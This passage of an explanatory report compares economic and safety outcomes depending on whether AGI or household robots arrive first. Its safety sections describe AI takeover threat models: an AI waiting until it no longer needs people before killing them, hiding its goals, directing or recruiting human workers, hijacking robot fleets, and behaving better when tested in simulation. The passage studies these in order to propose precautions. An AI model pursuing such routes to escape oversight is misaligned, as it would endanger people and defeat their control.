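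*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models robots, which replace routine labour, separately from AI, which replaces cognitive labour. Robots start earlier but spread slowly, while AI starts later and spreads faster and further. This pattern fits the history of factory machinery better than that of household robots. The model sets the elasticity between the two kinds of work at 1.2, so it has no ceiling, unlike Kording and Marinescu's model. Neither model's elasticity was measured directly.

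The same model uses depreciation rates of 5% a year for robots and 18% for AI computing equipment. At 18%, owners of AI would have to spend heavily on replacements just to keep their capacity. A household robot that lasted five years would lose about 20% of its value a year, so its owner would have the same problem.

In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) assume that AI lowers cognitive wages relative to manual wages and that traditional machinery does the opposite. In their model, governments should at first subsidise AI and tax traditional machinery. Once cognitive workers begin to consider manual jobs, governments should instead tax AI and subsidise both machinery and manual work. A universal basic income doesn't change these conclusions.

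### The industrial explosion

All these results depend on how long physical work stays scarce. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who have written for the research group Forethought, argue that AGI would end the scarcity quickly through what they call an "industrial explosion". Robots would build factories, which would make more robots, which would build more factories. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, describe three stages:

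- **People directed by AI:** AI plans production and tells human workers what to do. Output rises, but the number of workers still limits it.
- **Robot factories:** robots replace the workers and build copies of themselves. Estimates of the doubling time range from months to about two years.
- **Later technologies:** machines assemble products atom by atom. Davidson and MacAskill discuss doubling times as short as a week.

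*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the most detailed estimate for robot factories. Binder used official US data on what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 to calculate the fastest rate at which a fully automated economy could expand with that year's production methods. Output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. Even if robots and chips cost ten times as much, the rate would barely change, because they account for a small part of production.

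Today's economy can't grow like this because new factories would have no workers. It consumes about four-fifths of its output and uses most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Binder calculates that if an automated economy reinvested half of its output, both production and consumption would double every 20 months.

The transition would start more slowly. In Binder's simulation, total output takes several years to double, and electricity generation takes about four years. Robot makers go from almost nothing to tens of millions of robots within a few years.

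High profits would attract investment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that a $100,000 humanoid would return 200% a year, so the robot population could double within months even without outside investment. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot replaces labour costing $30 an hour. It would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock, but would take almost two years in a home where it saved ten hours a week. An industrial explosion could therefore be well under way before many households had a robot.

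The week-long doubling times are much more speculative. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that duckweed, a floating plant, can double its mass in under 48 hours. But duckweed only has to copy itself, whereas an industrial economy has to make thousands of different products.

Binder's argument also assumes that an AI able to do every remote job can operate a robot. In support, he notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld using simple two-fingered hooks. This is good evidence that factories don't need human-like hands, especially if engineers redesign the tools. But an AGI that can do knowledge work might not be able to control robots well, and then the explosion would start later.

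### Materials, regulation and testing

Factories and parts are the most immediate obstacle. Denain and Rivière expect far fewer robots than Binder does, partly because their estimates leave out AI managers and robots that build robots. They think such robots would eventually greatly speed up production, but only after manufacturers had deployed many capable ones.

Raw materials are less of a problem at first. Mining is only about 1% of output, so Binder argues that even much more expensive minerals would hardly slow growth. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels could lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years. This is compatible with Korinek and Suh's pessimism about fixed resources, because their model covers decades of growth, while Binder considers only the first few doublings.

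Some tasks might also be hard to automate. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, everyone whose job had disappeared could move to it, so output could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This assumes that the displaced workers could and would do the remaining task, which is doubtful for work such as surgery.

Regulation would probably slow household robots more than factories. Binder argues that if one state banned automated production, investors would build in a neighboring state, and that a country which refused it would fall behind its rivals. This is persuasive for steel or solar panels, which companies can make almost anywhere. But a company that wants to sell household robots in Germany can't avoid German rules by building them elsewhere, because the robots have to work in German homes.

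Household robots would also take longer to test than factory robots, because they can't be kept away from people as easily. AGI could design better tests and analyse the results, but the robots would still have to run for the millions of hours in the earlier safety example. After AGI, household robots could therefore arrive several years later than robot factories.

### If AGI came well before robots

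Office workers would lose the most. In the two-input model, their pay falls almost to zero unless they move to physical work. Korinek and Suh's simulation suggests wages could recover later, but people with expensive training and large mortgages would lose a lot in the meantime.

Electricians, builders and nurses would be in a much better position, at least until displaced office workers retrained. Pay for cleaners and care workers is harder to predict. The model implies that their work becomes more valuable, but many of the households that hire cleaners rely on office salaries. Former office workers could also learn to clean within weeks, so competition for the jobs would increase just as customers cut back. Nursing is better protected because it requires qualifications. Where governments pay for care, wages would also depend on whether those governments could replace the lost income tax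 from office workers.

AGI without robots would do little to reduce unpaid housework. It could plan meals, order food and fill in forms, but people would still have to scrub the bath. A family that lost an office salary might also stop paying its cleaner and do the work itself. That would lower GDP even if the house stayed as clean, because GDP includes a cleaner's wages but not unpaid housework.

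Owners of chips and data centres would do very well at first. Korinek and Suh find that computing equipment earns unusually high returns while it is scarce, but further investment eventually brings those returns down to normal. Owners of land and buildings might keep their gains for longer, since nobody can duplicate assets such as a city-centre hospital.

### If robots came well before AGI

If robots came first, manual workers would lose and office workers would gain. A machine that could clean any home could probably also clean hotels and stock shelves. If a robot cost $11.50 for each hour of work it saved, as in the earlier subscription example, few customers would pay a person $30 for the same job. Displaced cleaners would also have more trouble moving into office work than office workers would have moving into cleaning.

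They would have more time to adjust, however, because factories would take years to build enough robots to replace most manual workers.

Care workers might keep their jobs longer than cleaners. Robots could do the laundry and help with lifting while people provided company, noticed symptoms and dealt with emergencies. Employers could use the time saved to improve care or to give each worker more clients. The models don't distinguish between these outcomes, although the difference matters a lot to care workers and the people they look after.

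The largest gain could be time saved on unpaid housework. If 13 million American homes, about a tenth of the total, each saved ten hours a week, they would save 6.8 billion hours a year, worth about $200 billion at $30 an hour. GDP would include about $78 billion in robot subscriptions but not the value of the time saved, unless people used it for paid work. Women would benefit most, because they do most of the unpaid housework in nearly every country.

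Ownership of robots could be more widely spread than ownership of AGI, because families could buy their own. If they subscribed instead, the maker would keep more of the benefit. Much of the profit would probably go to Chinese manufacturers, while AGI's profits would go more to the United States.

### If both came at about the same time

Total output would grow fastest in this case, but workers would have no other kind of work to move into. In the two-input model, output increases tenfold while workers' total pay stays the same. Workers do worse in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, where wages collapse.

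In the first few years, Binder expects companies to compete for machinery and construction workers, so factories could hire more people while the boom lasted. The prices of physical goods would rise at first, and household robots might become more expensive just as they became good enough to buy. Later, robots could make more robots cheaply, and most unpaid housework could become optional.

Some paid work might survive because customers prefer a person to do it. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples, while Binder mentions babysitting and singing. Childcare and elderly care could provide far more jobs than the priesthood. If people insisted on human carers and could afford them, care wages might stay high after most other wages had fallen.

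Governments could also slow automation to protect wages. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, slowing automation from year 14 keeps wages growing, but the economy eventually produces only a small fraction of what it could have. Sharing the income from machines would reduce output much less. In the two-input model, machine owners receive nine-tenths of output. If everyone owned an equal share of the machines, the average person would be ten times as rich as before, whereas under unequal ownership, people who owned no machines would still have only their wages.

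## How the order affects safety

If AGI came well before capable robots, it would depend on people for everything physical, including the power supply and repairs that kept it running. If robots came first, millions of them could already be in homes when someone developed an AI able to make full use of them.

### Why an AI without robots needs people

AI Impacts, which publishes research on the effects of advanced AI, points out that people run the power plants, mend the grid and replace AI chips, which last about five to seven years. The supply chain for new chips is one of the most complicated in the world, and much of the know-how exists only in engineers' heads. An AI that killed everyone would therefore soon stop working. An AI with long-term goals would have a strong reason to wait until machines could do all this work before killing people.

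An AI could try to learn the missing skills first, but people would probably notice, because it is much easier to see that an AI is practising chip manufacture than to tell whether it is lying about its goals. Being able to see this may be the most useful safety benefit of AGI coming before household robots.

One reader objected that the argument leaves out ways an AI might get around these problems, such as keeping unused chips as spares. The argument also doesn't apply to an AI without long-term goals, or to a person who uses AI to do harm.

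Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, reached a similar conclusion in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team found that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to win people's help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. An AI without robots would lack the last of these. On this analysis, if AGI came first, it could not cause extinction for a while, but it could still kill a great many people.

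The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI could take control while killing far fewer people. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the country. An AI that had taken control could keep people alive to work for it and decide their fate later. The comparison with Rotterdam is a bit misleading, because Germany also had an army in the Netherlands. An AI without robots would have to find people willing to fight for it, or make a threat that everyone believed.

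### Paying, persuading and directing people

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks an AI could plausibly control the world while depending on people for important physical tasks. It could give workers cameras and earpieces and tell them what to do. Timothy B. Lee, who debated Cotra in Asterisk, is much more sceptical about robots, but he agrees that an AI could in theory run a society this way at least a decade before robots could replace the workers. He hopes that people would refuse. Companies might set up such arrangements for ordinary commercial reasons. *The industrial explosion* estimates that having AI direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold.

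A small market for this kind of work already exists. The website RentAHuman opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people for physical tasks, and it now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) describes someone who earned $70 for standing in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign about having been hired by an AI, though an artist had placed the order. A researcher who examined 779 listings found that 87% were labeled "human" and only 9% came from a declared AI agent.

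Those labels are unreliable. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 tasks from the site's first weeks. About a third had arrived through software connections instead of the web page, and the site labelled all of these as human. A person may still have been behind them, but workers had no reliable way to tell. The median pay offered was $25, and the typical task attracted 29 applications. Some tasks were fraudulent or otherwise abusive. Simple screening rules, which the site lacked, would have caught 52 suspicious tasks with one false alarm.

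This is good evidence that many people will take small jobs from an employer they know nothing about, but weak evidence that they would knowingly help an AI take power, or that an AI could recruit a power station's engineers through a website. However, an AI that managed an ordinary company could direct the company's existing staff, who might have no reason to suspect anything.

An AI could do serious harm through computers alone. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* lists hacking, manipulating people and building wealth among the possible routes to power, and none requires a robot. A lack of robots therefore limits an AI's ability to survive without people much more than its ability to hurt them.

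### How long the dependence would last

Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after all humans died. Yamakawa (2024) also treats this ability as fundamentally different from intelligence. In January 2026, Cotra thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never happening. His median estimate is 50 years.

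Cotra and Lee disagree partly about what holds robots back. Cotra suspects that the main problem is the robots' AI, which is improving quickly, while Lee emphasises hands, durability and repair costs. Lee also thinks the last few tasks left to humans will need a lot of people because the work is spread across many places. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile. Cotra expects robots to become more general and take over such tasks, and AI to learn unwritten skills through training or trial and error.

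If someone demonstrated knowledge-work AGI in 2028, Cotra's forecast would leave at most about eight years before AI could do without people, and Lee's would leave almost fifty. Lee might well shorten his estimate if AGI came that soon.

This dependence could end years before household robots are common, because robot factories could already be running by then. A long wait for household robots therefore wouldn't guarantee a long period of safety.

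The protection would also weaken gradually. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI might be able to keep running with willing or coerced helpers even if everyone else went on strike.

### A fleet that stronger AI could take over

The safety argument for adopting household robots first is that people could learn from accidents while the AI controlling the robots was still fairly weak. Insurers would collect claims data, courts would decide who pays, and regulators would practise recalls. Standards and liability rules for household robots were unsettled in 2026, so a few years of experience would help settle them.

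But much of the safety record would be out of date as soon as makers installed a far more capable AI. Accidents such as dropped plates also provide little evidence about an AI that causes harm on purpose. The more lasting benefit would be working institutions, such as inspectors who know how to investigate a robot and a recall system that reaches every owner.

The main danger is that the robots would already be in use when stronger AI arrived. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, warn that millions of robots, including cars and drones as well as household machines, could be one software update away from serving a hostile state, a criminal group or an AI that nobody controls. They worry most about AGI in robots that move easily, have dexterous hands and carry enough computing power to run the AI on board. They still expect robots' benefits to outweigh the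 risks in most settings, and think good security practice could reduce those risks.

A software update could plausibly make old robots more capable, as GPT-6 Astra's control of simulated arms suggests, but it couldn't improve their hands. AGI might also be too large to run on a household robot's chip. The robot would then need a data-centre connection, which someone could cut.

Household robots would also depend on people, because they need daily charging and regular repairs. A hijacked fleet could injure many people in a few days, but it would give an AI a poor workforce for running power stations.

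The danger also depends on how long household robots have been on sale when AGI arrives. After one year, the fleet would still be small because factories take time to expand, but after ten years it could be enormous.

Stopping a large fleet could be slow. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a research group on the safety of AI in robots, point out that someone may have to visit the homes, hospitals and warehouses where the robots are. If the 28,000 technicians in the earlier repair estimate each visited 20 homes a day, they would need more than three weeks to reach 13 million robots. A remote shutdown command would be far quicker, but a permanent connection also gives attackers a way to access the robots.

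### Soldiers, workers and concentration of power

Rulers need other people's cooperation. A general who attempts a coup needs soldiers who obey, and a government that loses its workers' support may face strikes. In August 1991, a coup in Moscow failed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

Robots could weaken this check. Alt and colleagues argue that a sufficiently automated military would cut the number of people who must agree to a coup from thousands to a few at the top. They also expect economic power to become more concentrated, because only very large companies can afford the factories, supply chains and repair services a robot fleet needs.

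This could happen before AGI. If each robot needed its own operator, an army of 100,000 robots would still need 100,000 people who could refuse an order. At Waymo's ratio of one remote assistant for every 43 cars, the army would need about 2,300 operators on duty. Combat is much harder to automate than driving, so armies may not reach that ratio for a long time. But even a smaller reduction in operators could make a coup easier.

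AGI without robots would weaken a different check on a ruler's power, because it could replace many of the officials who collect taxes, monitor communications and plan operations. The ruler would still need people to make arrests and guard buildings. Robots without AGI would leave a ruler dependent on engineers and administrators. With both technologies, a ruler might need very few people. Planned Obsolescence describes a possible later stage at which human involvement would only slow down AI production. Cotra expects that by then every country will rely on a fully automated military, which AI systems could easily use to take over.

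A company that makes laundry robots could use the same factories and suppliers to produce military machines, which would be more useful in a coup. A government could also use the laundry robots' cameras to watch people at home. If many households owned robots, more people would share the economic benefits, but the company that controlled the software updates would still have considerable power over everyone's robots.

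### Security, privacy and injuries so far

Some humanoids already have serious security flaws. Fierce Network's *Hacked humanoid robots are an emerging security threat* reports that researchers found a way to take over humanoids used by laboratories, universities and police agencies. They also found that a compromised robot could infect others nearby, and that one model sent data to China without its user's consent. These are mostly researchers' findings, not attacks on the public, but hackers have attacked simpler home robots. In 2024, they took control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities and shouted abuse at the owners through the speakers.

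Remote operation adds a privacy problem even when nobody hacks the robot. 1X promises to blur people's faces when an employee steers its NEO humanoid, but SMARTmania notes that this doesn't hide letters on the table. NEO may also send some sensor data to the company's servers while it works on its own, although 1X says it doesn't store those data. Owners can refuse to let 1X train on their data.

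Such promises may not be enough. In 2020, test versions of iRobot's Roomba photographed the homes of people who had agreed to provide training data. Contract workers labelling the pictures in Venezuela shared some of them in private online groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. iRobot and the labelling company both said this broke their agreements. A humanoid films the home from adult eye height and can open doors, so its recordings could be much more revealing.

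There is very little evidence about injuries from household humanoids because so few are in use. Even a small machine can hurt someone unexpectedly. In 2015, a robot vacuum in South Korea sucked in the hair of a woman sleeping on the floor. The best-known legal complaint about humanoids comes from Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety. He sued the company in November 2025, alleging that it fired him after he warned that its robots were strong enough to fracture a person's skull. Figure denied this and said it dismissed him for poor performance. The case concerns a risk to workers and future customers, and Gruendel did not allege that a robot had fractured anyone's skull.

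### Whether AI recognises household dangers

A secure robot can still be dangerous if its AI overlooks hazards it creates. ElMallah and colleagues describe IS-Bench, a simulated test of this problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the chores but only 33.8% safely, so more than half of its successes were unsafe. A company that measured only completed chores would have missed the safety problem.

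GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models are more capable. In the HomeLoop test described earlier, the newer models' more common mistake was intervening when they shouldn't. But HomeLoop isn't comparable to IS-Bench, because it mostly covers responses to alarms and everyday requests, while IS-Bench covers the side effects of chores.

Extra caution can make a robot less useful. In another test, SafeAgentBench, a filter that blocked unsafe steps also refused many safe tasks. Narrower checks may work better. RoboGuard, for example, compares each plan with safety rules before the robot acts on it. When people deliberately tried to trick the robot, this reduced the share of unsafe plans from 92% to below 2.5%. Some unsafe plans may still get through, and a safe plan can go wrong if the robot slips.

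Robots are also harder to check than chatbots. Alt and colleagues note that most methods for testing and controlling AI were designed for language, while a robot's output is movement. They worry that advanced models will recognise a simulation and behave better in it than they would in a real kitchen. Testing in real homes avoids this but is slow, and researchers can't ethically put a child in danger to see what the robot does.

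### Precautions for each order

Several precautions would help whichever technology came first:

| Precaution | When it helps most | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Verified, gradual software updates | Either order | Delays urgent security fixes |
| A switch that cuts power to the motors | Either order | A two-legged robot may fall |
| Compulsory reports of injuries, near misses and break-ins | Either order | Companies may fear lawsuits |
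| Human approval of military force | Either order | Rivals may act faster |
| Screening of jobs that AI agents offer people | AGI first | AI could direct ordinary employees instead |
| Tracking how many people AI's supply chain needs | AGI first | Nobody has a good count |
| Limits on robots' strength, abilities and onboard computing | Robots first | Makes robots less useful |
| New tests before a stronger AI controls existing robots | Robots first | Slow and expensive |

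Updating robots gradually is a small burden compared with the harm it could prevent. Suppose a maker with a million robots sends each update to 1% of them for a week. At four hours a day, those 10,000 robots would run for 280,000 hours. If they caused no harm, the maker could be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the rate was below about one harmful event per 93,000 hours. The trial would catch many accidental faults before the update reached the rest of the fleet. It wouldn't catch an AI that behaved well until it controlled the whole fleet, so the maker would also need to restrict who can issue updates and let owners disconnect their robots.

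A stop switch should work even if the robot's main software has failed or been hijacked. Grid Robotics proposes a separate monitor that can slow or stop the robot without waiting for a command from the AI, which would help when nobody is close enough to press a button. But the monitor is also software, so the robot still needs a physical switch. Makers can add one cheaply at the factory, while adding it to 13 million robots later would take weeks of home visits.

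Incident reports would be useful before robots become common, because a single maker may see too few accidents to recognise a pattern. American regulators have required reports of crashes involving automated cars since 2021. A similar rule for household robots would also need to cover near misses and security breaches, and to require each report to state which software version was running.

If AGI came first, governments would have more reason to watch power stations, mines and chip factories for signs that AI could manage without people. They might also be able to slow or shut down dangerous AI by restricting its electricity supply. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* suggests investigating this, but acknowledges that data centres can generate their own power and that electricity is less concentrated than chip production.

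If robots came first, the most important decisions would be about what millions of machines could physically do. Vermeer and colleagues recommend designing robots for safety from the start, favouring specialised machines, requiring minimum levels of security and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. They found few, if any, comprehensive restrictions that wouldn't harm economic competitiveness. Specialisation is a particular drawback for household robots, since people want one machine that can do many chores. Makers could still limit a robot's strength and speed, which would make it less dangerous if hijacked but still able to fold laundry.
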